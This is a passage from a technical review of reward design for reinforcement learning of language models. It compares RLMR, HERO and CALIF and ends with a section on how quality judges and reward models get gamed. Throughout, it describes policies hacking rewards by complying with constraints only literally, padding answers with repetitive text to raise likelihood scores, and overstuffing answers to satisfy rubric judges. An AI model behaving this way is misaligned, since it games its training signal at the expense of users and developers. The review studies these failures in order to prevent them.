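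A larger gap makes the problem worse. The paper generally sets $g$ to 0.5, which is small for a reward model whose scores reach 8 or 9. If scores ranged from 0 to 1, the same gap would raise the penalty to 1.85 and B's advantage to +0.60.

The method discourages empty responses when good compliant ones are common. If every response in a group passes, none is penalized and quality alone determines the advantages. If some responses fail, B's advantage is negative only when enough compliant responses score higher than B to keep the group average above B's score. The rule therefore prevents GRPO from reinforcing violations, but by itself it doesn't prevent responses that comply only literally.

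The formula also needs two exceptions. If every response fails, $n - k$ is zero, and no common penalty can put them all below their own average, so the team drops these groups. If the violating responses already score far below the average, the formula gives a negative $\delta$, which would raise their scores, so the paper requires $\delta$ to be positive.

### Results on creative writing

Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with four kinds of reward, using prompts from a set of 8,739 writing tasks. The equal-weight average scales the quality score and the verifier's result to between 0 and 1 and averages them. The score on WriteEval, the team's own benchmark, is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference answer. Human experts picked each reference answer from the responses of six strong models, so low win rates are expected. ComplexBench, like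 IFEval, measures constraint satisfaction.

| Training reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Verifier only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal-weight average | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR without group filtering | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
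| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training on the verifier alone made the writing worse, much as checker-only training lowered response quality in other experiments. It also produced the best ComplexBench score but slightly lowered the IFEval score. ComplexBench uses separate questions about each part of a prompt, like the verifier's checklist. IFEval uses code to count words and sentences, and language models count poorly.

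Training on writing quality alone instead lengthened responses to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes length limits hard to meet.

The August 2025 version of the paper gives two WritingBench scores for this run, 6.35 in the text and 7.05 in the table. The AAAI version, published in March 2026, gives 7.05 in both places. With the corrected figure, the equal-weight average scores barely higher than quality alone on WritingBench, and it scores lower on WriteEval.

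RLMR beat the average on all four benchmarks, but the penalty accounts for only part of the lead. RLMR also drops groups in which all responses fail, all score very high or all score very low, and samples new prompts to replace them. Without this filtering, its lead on WritingBench shrank from 0.80 points to 0.21. The gain on IFEval comes from the penalty, since filtering lowered that score slightly.

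The team compared RLMR with only one fixed weighting, an equal average. Because RLMR is itself a weighted sum within each group, a better baseline would be the best fixed weighting, which may be far from an equal average.

On three other models, the team compared RLMR only with the equal-weight average. RLMR did better on every benchmark for Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it raised IFEval from 56.38% to 60.94% and WriteEval from 1.46% to 3.57%, but lowered ComplexBench from 53.91% to 52.35%.

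The human evaluation is harder to interpret. On 200 prompts from WriteEval, raters preferred RLMR's response to the quality-only model's in 45.5% of comparisons and to the equal-weight model's in 33.5%. Liao and colleagues consider this a substantial advantage, but the remaining comparisons include both ties and losses, so the win rates alone don't show how large it is. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, and the paper doesn't explain how this relates to the other two figures.

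One of the paper's case studies raises doubts about putting compliance first. A doctor asks for a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, with exact sentences to open and close the body. The quality-only model wrote a warm letter without the required opening and got 3 points. The equal-weight model included both sentences, but the text between them read like a template, and it got 2. RLMR's letter included both sentences, read more naturally, and got 4. The doctor could paste the missing sentence into the quality-only letter in a few seconds but would have to rewrite the equal-weight one. In another case, a request for a concise message from a chief executive, the quality-only response was far too long and got the lowest rating. How much a violation matters seems to depend on how easily the user can repair it.

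### Separate bands for passing and failing responses

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the reward model a fixed range on each side of the verifier's decision. Their method is called HERO, for Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization. It first splits each group into responses that pass and responses that fail. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores $S$ so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

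$$q = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The rescaled score then determines the response's place in its band:

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha q & \text{if the response fails} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta q & \text{if the response passes} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, failing responses earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The team uses 0.05 for problems that the verifier can check easily and 0.1 for the others. Every passing response earns more than every failing one as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1.

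In the leaves example, the rewards are 1.05 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.05 for D. The advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, which is close to checker-only training. B's advantage is much higher than under RLMR because the narrow band keeps its reward close to A's. Widening both bands to 0.1 lowers B's advantage only to +0.78. If only one response passes, the formula gives it $1 - \beta$ whether it is a good explanation or an empty one, since there is no other passing response to compare it with.

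The bands limit the reward model's influence only in groups with both passes and failures. If every response passes or every response fails, quality alone determines the advantages, as with a weighted sum. In a group of responses like C and D, HERO would train the policy to write longer explanations that break the three-sentence limit, while RLMR would drop the group.

The method also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely, which the team takes as a sign of difficulty. It multiplies the rewards by

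$$w(\sigma_u) = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + \exp\big(-k(\sigma_u - \bar{\sigma})\big)}$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for one prompt, $\bar{\sigma}$ is its running average over prompts, and $k$ sets how quickly the weight rises. The main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2.0 with $k = 5$, while the appendix gives 0.4 to 3.0 with $k = 6$.

This formula multiplies the reward of every response to a prompt by the same factor. Under standard GRPO, that has no effect, because the factor cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Yet the team reports that the weighting raised average accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on easily checked tests. The software may instead apply the weight after the division, since the section on this step is titled "advantage reweighting".

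### What the mathematics experiments support

Tao and colleagues tested HERO only on mathematics, where the verifier compares the final answer with a known solution. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base briefly on its own correct solutions, then on 2,000 problems. One training set contained problems whose answers the verifier handles well, another contained problems whose answers it handles badly, and the third mixed the two. Each cell below gives the average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers, followed by the average on two tests where GPT-4o compares the answers with the solutions.

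| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixture | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. The verifier did worst when the training problems were hard to check, because it rejected most responses, leaving many groups with no differences in reward. Accuracy on the easily checked tests fell slightly below 48.2%, its level before reinforcement learning. HERO also had the highest averages on OctoThinker, a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, where it beat the better of the other two rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

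The bands also did better than a weighted sum of the same two scores. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, the sum scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easily checked tests, compared with HERO's 62.0%. On hard-to-check problems, HERO averaged 66.3% over two tests, and the best sum scored 61.4%. If the sum's score is also an average, HERO's lead is 4.9 points. Comparing 61.4% with HERO's 73.2% gives a lead of 11.8 points, but the 73.2% comes from only one of the two tests, HardVerify-Math.

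A further experiment tested each band separately. On tests with easily checked answers, accuracy was 59.4% when all passes earned one reward and all failures another. It rose to 60.3% with graded passes, 61.4% with graded failures and 62.0% with both. Grading the failures mattered more, which makes sense in mathematics because a rejected solution may be mostly or entirely right. For literal compliance, grading the passes matters more, because A and B both pass. HERO's results therefore provide little evidence of how well it would distinguish a real explanation from three empty sentences.

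Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a better one of 72 billion parameters didn't help much either. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easily checked tests and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on the hard ones.

### When the verifier is wrong

Both methods rank responses by the verifier's verdict before the quality score, so a verifier mistake can reverse the direction of training. The next table repeats the leaves example with two such mistakes. In one, the verifier rejects A, the good three-sentence explanation. In the other, it accepts C, which has five sentences. The table uses a gap of 0.1 for RLMR and a band-width setting of 0.05 for HERO.

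| Response | RLMR, no mistake | HERO, no mistake | RLMR, A rejected | HERO, A rejected | RLMR, C accepted | HERO, C accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.35 | +1.09 | −0.41 | −0.54 | +0.67 | +0.61 |
| B | +0.27 | +0.90 | +1.63 | +1.73 | −1.12 | +0.45 |
| C | −0.18 | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.47 | +1.27 | +0.67 |
| D | −1.44 | −1.09 | −1.08 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −1.73 |

Rejecting A is the worse mistake for both methods. B becomes the only response that passes, so training strongly reinforces it and penalizes both real explanations. If the verifier instead wrongly accepts C, D is the only recognized violation, and RLMR adds no penalty because D already scores well below the average. Quality alone then determines RLMR's advantages, so B's is negative and C's is the highest. HERO also ranks C first but still reinforces B.

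Mathematical verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Tao and colleagues tested several on 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats. The best program recognized 68.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Another, from a separate library, recognized only 38.6% and failed on differences such as the order of items in a list. The reward model recognized 91.7% at a low cutoff, but about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

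HERO is designed for this pattern, but it can only partly correct the verifier's mistakes. A correct answer that the verifier rejects gets a higher reward than other rejected answers. But if the verifier accepts any answer in the group, the rejected one gets at most 0.05, while accepted answers get at least 0.95. It usually gets a positive advantage only when the verifier rejects the whole group, and RLMR's filtering would discard that group, including any correct answers in it.

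Code rarely makes mistakes when checking word limits and keywords. If every response in a group fails such a check, they probably all broke the constraint, so dropping the group, as RLMR does, is safer. A prompted verifier like RLMR's can make both kinds of mistake on these constraints, so developers could combine RLMR's penalty with VERIF's division of work, in which code checks the hard constraints and a judge checks only the soft ones.

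### Stricter ordering in later work

RLMR calculates the smallest penalty that puts violations below the average, but a developer can also choose a large fixed penalty. *UniCreative* (2026), another method for creative writing, uses a constant of 5.0 for structural violations and caps its length penalties at the same value. A penalty larger than the quality score's full range guarantees that compliant responses rank first, but it also makes quality differences small compared with the penalty. In the leaves example, subtracting 5 from C and D gives A an advantage of +1.11 and B an advantage of +0.87.

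Fixed penalties can also affect more than compliance. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards of −1 and 0 for invalid output when models generate formal descriptions of processes. The choice made no significant difference for Llama 3.1 8B, which had already learned to produce valid output. For Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the penalty lowered syntactic quality from 0.888 to 0.750, and the model used essentially the same structure for every input. The penalty had apparently prevented this repetition, though the comparison doesn't show how.

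Another way to impose a strict order is to sort the responses. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) ranks all correct responses above all incorrect ones, then sorts the correct responses into bins by length, with the shortest first. The reward model decides the order only within a bin. This is a *lexicographic* order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

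The order of the criteria matters a great deal when a constraint check replaces correctness. With the three-sentence check and bins of 20 words, B (15 words) would rank first in the group, ahead of A (36 words), regardless of their reward model scores. A short response can pass a constraint checker without answering the request, whereas a short correct answer in mathematics is still correct.

Work from 2026 applies this kind of ordering more often to correctness than to instruction constraints. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites earlier uses in multimodal training and in mathematical reasoning, where a reward for reasoning quality counts only if the final answer is correct. One exception is *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026), in which a response to an instruction-following prompt earns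 the conciseness reward only if it meets the constraint. This prevents brevity from making up for a violation, but an empty response that complies can still earn both rewards.

*HIPO* (2026) comes closer to the problem of combining constraints with answer quality. It treats the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) as a set of constraints and the user's prompt as the request. One judge scores compliance with the system prompt, and another scores how well the response serves the user, ignoring the system prompt's conditions. The method uses constrained reinforcement learning, which usually maximizes one score while keeping the average of another above a set level. Once the policy reaches that level, further compliance earns no reward, which reduces the incentive to sacrifice usefulness for it. But an average doesn't guarantee that any particular response complies,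 and a policy could reach the required level by following easy instructions and ignoring hard ones.

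## Using the model's own likelihood instead of a judge

A judge or reward model adds computation to every training step. Yoon and colleagues avoid this by taking the quality signal from the reference policy, which GRPO's penalty term already uses. Their method, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), gives a compliant response a small bonus if it is about as likely as the reference policy's own answers to the request. Their derivation from Bayes' rule includes a term that checker-only training leaves out, and the bonus stands in for that term.

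### Scoring a response without its constraint

To score a response $y$, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ reads the request $x$ without the constraint, followed by the finished response. It assigns a probability to each token given everything before it, and the score is the average of the logarithms:

$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. On IFBench, Qwen3-1.7B's responses averaged −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.22. After checker-only training, they averaged −5.91, or about 0.003. The trained model was writing responses that the original model would hardly ever give to the same requests.

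Hiding the constraint from the reference policy matters because, if the prompt asked for exactly five numbers, "No. 0 1 2 3 4" might be a fairly likely response. Without the constraint in the prompt, that response is very unlikely, while a full explanation that happens to contain five numbers loses only a little likelihood.

The log-probabilities are averaged because their sum falls with every extra token, which favors short responses. But a model can raise the average by padding its response with predictable text. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports both problems in a small model rewarded for its own confidence on mathematics problems. Multiplying the token probabilities led to very short answers, and averaging over tokens led to repetitive ones.

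### When likelihood is the reward

Yoon and colleagues tested the simplest use of the score on Qwen3-1.7B. They added a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ to the checkers' reward for every response that met at least one constraint. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than after checker-only training, and average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, against a limit of 2,048. The share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177, so most of the added text was repetition.

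The three-sentence prompt about autumn leaves shows how this can happen. Suppose A, the good explanation, has an average log-likelihood of −1.3, and B, the empty response, has 20 tokens and an average of −2.4. If B's last sentence continues by repeating a phrase for 80 more tokens at −0.1 each, B's average rises to −0.56. The padded response then gets a reward of 1.057, and the good explanation gets 1.027. If every response in the group passes the check, GRPO scales this small difference up to full-sized advantages.

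Researchers knew about this weakness before they used likelihood in such rewards. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 people to rate sentences of varying likelihood under a language model. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, and the most likely text was often extremely repetitive. The team proposed discarding any text above a likelihood cutoff. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, found that people preferred text whose log-likelihood was within one standard deviation of the model's average. Both results suggest rewarding text within a range of likelihoods rather than the most likely text.

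*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to simplify news paragraphs and scored fluency by comparing the simplified text's average log-likelihood with the original paragraph's. The score reached its maximum once the simplified text matched the original, so making the text more predictable than that earned no extra fluency reward.

Rewarding likelihood directly can also work. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) used the likelihood of each response under a separate, larger model as the only reward. Judges preferred the trained models to the untrained ones in every comparison, and Gorbett and Shirazi saw no collapse into repetition. Their method compares each token with the tokens at the same position in the group's other responses, so a predictable ending can't make up for a bad opening. They also had no constraint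 checker, which could have pushed the policy toward empty answers that need padding. But their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they didn't test long training runs, where such problems might still appear.

Developers can also prevent padding by scoring a fixed reference answer, which the policy doesn't write. *RLPR* (2025) bases the reward on the probability the policy assigns to this answer after its reasoning, and *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the log-likelihood instead. Both methods need a known good answer for each prompt, and for constrained prompts that answer would also have to meet the constraint.

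### A lower and an upper bound

CALIF scores the policy's own text but sets limits for each prompt. Before training, the reference policy generates one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone, then scores both given only the request. The constrained response's score is the lower bound $\ell_0$, because training shouldn't make the model follow the request less closely than it did before. The unconstrained response's score is the upper bound $\ell_1$, because a response much more predictable than the model's natural answer is probably padded.

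Let $v$ be the share of constraints that a new response meets and $\ell$ its average log-likelihood. Its reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response that meets no constraint always earns 0. Sometimes the constrained response is more likely than the unconstrained one, so $\ell_0$ is above $\ell_1$. In that case, no response gets the bonus, responses up to $\ell_1$ keep the checkers' reward, and those above it earn 0.

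The training prompts have at most five constraints, so each one is worth at least 0.2 points, and a bonus of 0.1 can't make up for missing one. Points for good writing can make up for a missed constraint in the rule by Pyatkin and colleagues when $V$ is the share of constraints met.

For the leaves prompt, suppose the bounds are −1.6 and −1.0. A, at −1.3, earns 1.1, B, at −2.4, earns 1, and the two responses that break the limit earn 0. The advantages are +1.09 for A, +0.90 for B and −1.00 for the others, close to those from checker-only training. The bonus has much more influence when every response in the group complies. In a group with two responses like A and two like B, checker-only training gives all four an advantage of 0, while CALIF gives the good explanations +1 and the empty ones −1.

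The size of the bonus cancels out in groups where all responses get the same checker reward, which may explain why it mattered so little in the experiments. Yoon and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1.0 on Qwen3-1.7B, and in every case constraint satisfaction rose and quality stayed near its original level. A bonus of 0.001 has almost no effect in a group where some responses pass and others fail, so the bonus probably has much of its effect in groups with equal checker rewards.

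With 80 tokens of padding, B's average of −0.56 would be above the ceiling of −1.0 and so outside the rewarded range. But with only 20 tokens of padding, its average would be −1.25, which is inside the range. CALIF limits how much a policy can gain from predictable text, but it doesn't check whether the text has any substance.

The bounds are also noisy, because each comes from a single random response. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so a new response is as likely to fall below $\ell_0$ as above it. Likewise, a policy that met every constraint but still wrote exactly as it would without them would exceed $\ell_1$ about half the time and earn nothing. To test the effect of this noise, the team generated eight responses of each kind and set the bounds from 95% confidence intervals around their average scores. A narrower range gave 28.67% constraint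 satisfaction and a quality score of 4.04, and a wider one gave 30.67% and 4.00. The standard method gave 28.78% and 4.01, so the noise apparently did little harm.

The extra computation is small. Before training, the reference policy has to generate and score two responses per prompt, about 190,000 for the 95,373 prompts in the main experiments. During training, it processes each response at most once more, without the constraint. This is much faster than generating a judge's reasoning, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once. The method also doesn't require keeping a second model in memory.

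### Results on five model configurations

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning. They also trained Tülu 3 8B DPO, the model from Pyatkin and colleagues' main experiment. CALIF and checker-only training used the same prompts and settings, including a weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy. When a model wrote out its reasoning, CALIF scored only the final answer. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of IFBench responses from 1 to 10.

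| Average over five configurations | Before training | Checker-only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | 26.98% | 44.93% | 34.64% |
| Response quality | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Quality change, passed before and after | | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| Quality change, failed before and passed after | | −2.05 | −0.28 |

CALIF kept quality at its original level but improved compliance only 43% as much as checker-only training did. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two methods' responses, it chose CALIF's in 1,065 of 1,500 cases and checker-only training's in 222. The rest were ties, including cases where the verdict changed with the order of the responses.

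The third row gives the clearest evidence that CALIF prevents literal compliance, because quality didn't fall on prompts where the original model already complied. On the Python question that the checker-only model answered with just the word "config", the CALIF model still explained the code and scored 7, the same as before training.

The last row is harder to compare because the two methods learned to pass different prompts. Checker-only training made its largest gains on word-level constraints, the hardest type for the original models, but quality also fell most on those. CALIF learned fewer constraints overall, and the ones it learned may have been easier to combine with a good answer. Still, CALIF sometimes produced a good answer where checker-only training didn't. In the earlier example with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the CALIF model used the markers and also defined all four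 musical terms. It scored 6, while the checker-only model, which only listed the names, scored 1.

On Tülu 3 8B DPO, CALIF scored 29.78% on IFBench, about the same as the 30 that Pyatkin and colleagues got by adding a reward model with a fixed cutoff. The two experiments used different training settings, so the scores are weak evidence about which method is better, but they suggest that protecting answer quality reduces compliance by a similar amount under both.

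The evaluation also included three benchmarks where a language model judges responses against written criteria. AdvancedIF uses criteria written by experts, FollowBench adds constraints one at a time, and ComplexBench combines them with conditions and sequences of steps. They provide nine measures for each of the five configurations, or 45 comparisons. CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of these, while checker-only training did so in 14. CALIF beat checker-only training in 41, and all four exceptions were on ComplexBench's format score, the measure closest to what the checkers reward.

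These 45 comparisons aren't independent, since several score the same responses in different ways, and some differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Three of CALIF's five losses were on ComplexBench's utility score, which measures whether an answer is useful and factually correct. Those losses were at most 0.9 points, while checker-only training lowered the same score by up to 10 points. A false statement can be as likely as a true one, so it makes sense that a likelihood bonus would preserve factual quality rather than improve it.

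### Which parts of the method matter

Yoon and colleagues removed each bound in turn on Qwen3-1.7B. The last two columns give the average log-likelihood under the request alone and the average length in tokens.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Log-likelihood | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker-only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
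| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, even the least likely response gets the bonus if it meets a constraint, so the bonus no longer separates real explanations from empty ones. The results are then close to those of checker-only training. Without the upper bound, the policy can pad a weak answer until its average rises above $\ell_0$. Responses grew longer and quality fell by about half a point. Removing the upper bound did much less damage than using the direct bonus, probably because with a fixed bonus the policy gains nothing by raising likelihood further once it has passed the lower bound.

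The lower bound also seems to cause most of CALIF's loss in constraint satisfaction. Removing it raised constraint satisfaction by 14 points, while removing the upper bound raised it by 2. Many of the additional passing responses were very short, so users would not necessarily be worse off without them.

A simpler way to keep a model close to its original behavior is to strengthen GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference policy. On Qwen3-1.7B, the team varied the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.05 in checker-only training. At 0.05, quality stayed at 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point. CALIF gained 6.56 points at about the same quality. CALIF also worked without the penalty, so the penalty doesn't explain how it preserves answer quality.

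The penalty also discourages the model from learning to comply, but CALIF measures only how well the response fits the request, and a response can change a lot and still stay within the bounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same drawback with learned reward models. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward is accurate but limits how much the policy can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't repair the reward.

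In another setting, the penalty didn't protect quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first. They tried no penalty and four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a stronger judge's scores showed similar reward hacking in every run.

### Comparison with judge-based bonuses

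Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood test with a judge. A response earned the same bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one constraint and the judge's score exceeded that judge's average over the training data. This copies the fixed cutoff in Pyatkin and colleagues' rule but leaves out the deduction for poor answers. They tested two judges, the original model and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table includes two of the nine rubric measures: ComplexBench's utility score and the share of FollowBench responses that meet every constraint.

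| Model and source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | FollowBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 | 67.88% | 58.60% |
| Tülu 3 8B, self-judge | 28.11% | 4.64 | 60.28% | 57.69% |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 | 63.26% | 55.73% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33% | 4.95 | 70.35% | 63.16% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, self-judge | 39.33% | 5.23 | 69.96% | 61.90% |
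| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00% | 5.32 | 66.05% | 62.94% |

The judges produced higher quality scores in three of the four comparisons, but CALIF had the best result on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 8B and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. The larger judge did better than CALIF on both AdvancedIF measures for Qwen3-4B.

The quality scores give policies trained with a judge an advantage unrelated to how good their answers are, because Yoon and colleagues used the same judging prompt in training and evaluation. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the final scoring, but a policy that has learned to satisfy the prompt's criteria for one judge will probably also do well with another. CALIF never used the prompt in training, so its quality scores are a fairer test.

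CALIF's advantage over the judges may come from its bounds rather than from likelihood, because it sets them separately for each prompt, while the judges used one cutoff, the average score, for all prompts. Nearly every response to an easy request may exceed that cutoff, and no response to an awkward one may reach it, so the bonus cancels in both cases. A fairer test would set the judge's cutoff for each prompt at the score of the reference policy's constrained response. If that closed the gap, the bounds would explain CALIF's advantage, although CALIF would still need less compute.

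### Dependence on the starting model

CALIF assumes that the reference policy answers requests well. If the policy already responds to constraints with text such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4", the lower bound will be very low and equally empty responses can earn the bonus. Developers would therefore need to apply the method before checker-only training has damaged the model, or use an earlier checkpoint as the reference. The same problem can affect individual prompts, since even a good model may handle a hard constraint badly.

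The upper bound can also reject good responses. Some of the training constraints require the model to copy the prompt, and copied text is very predictable after the first few words. A correct copy might therefore have a higher likelihood than an ordinary answer and receive no reward. Quotations and standard code could cause similar problems, though the bound rises if the model's unconstrained answer would also contain them.

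The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the frontier models that also combined high compliance with poor answers. A larger model might need CALIF less, because it can more easily meet a constraint and still answer well, or it might find ways to stay within the bounds while saying little. Longer training could also expose such shortcuts. In the confidence-reward experiments by He and colleagues, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. CALIF's frozen reference and upper bound remove some of the causes of that collapse, but its runs lasted only three or four passes through the data.

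## How quality judges and reward models are gamed

Among a model's ordinary responses, a higher quality score usually means a better answer, and most ways of combining a checker with a quality signal rely on this. But reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highest, including responses that a judge or reward model overrates, so a policy can learn to satisfy both the checker and the judge and still answer badly.

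### Why a rising score can mean falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimize a reward model's score before the answers get worse. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and scored its responses with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

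In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The size of the reward model hardly affected $\alpha$, so larger models did better because their $\beta$ was smaller. The peak is sensitive to $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, for example, reducing $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 10.3 and raises it by about a quarter.

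More training comparisons also helped, but a larger policy's gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting policy as a smaller one's. Penalizing this distance had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited the damage but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. If its score were the true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for errors that raise the score. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. For quality to fall, the reward model has to consistently overrate some bad responses, which may be so rare before training that tests miss them.

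*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible responses whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time, but the reward model scores the third highest. The table uses invented rewards of 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64 for the three responses. Its first column gives the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allows more optimization.

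| Penalty strength | Share of the overrated response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second response with the better first one, so reward and quality rise together. After that, the model can increase the reward only by writing the overrated response more often.

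### The same pattern with language-model judges

Judges that score each criterion in a rubric have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each checkpoint, a panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones.

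The judge's score kept rising, while the panel's leveled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one, consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size matters little.

The judge made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that weren't in the answer, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A policy can exploit all three by mentioning more topics without getting any of them right.

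### Longer answers that cover more

Judges and reward models often favor long, heavily formatted answers, and rubrics can add to this preference. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out.

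Training with a much better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't remove this incentive. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more incorrect claims.

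*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar trade-off in clinical consultations. With a reward that adds up criteria, the policy's coverage score rose 5 points, while its appropriateness score fell 28 points, to less than half its original level.

Correcting for length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which use no reward model. Answer quality still followed Gao and colleagues' formula, and it declined even with a length correction.

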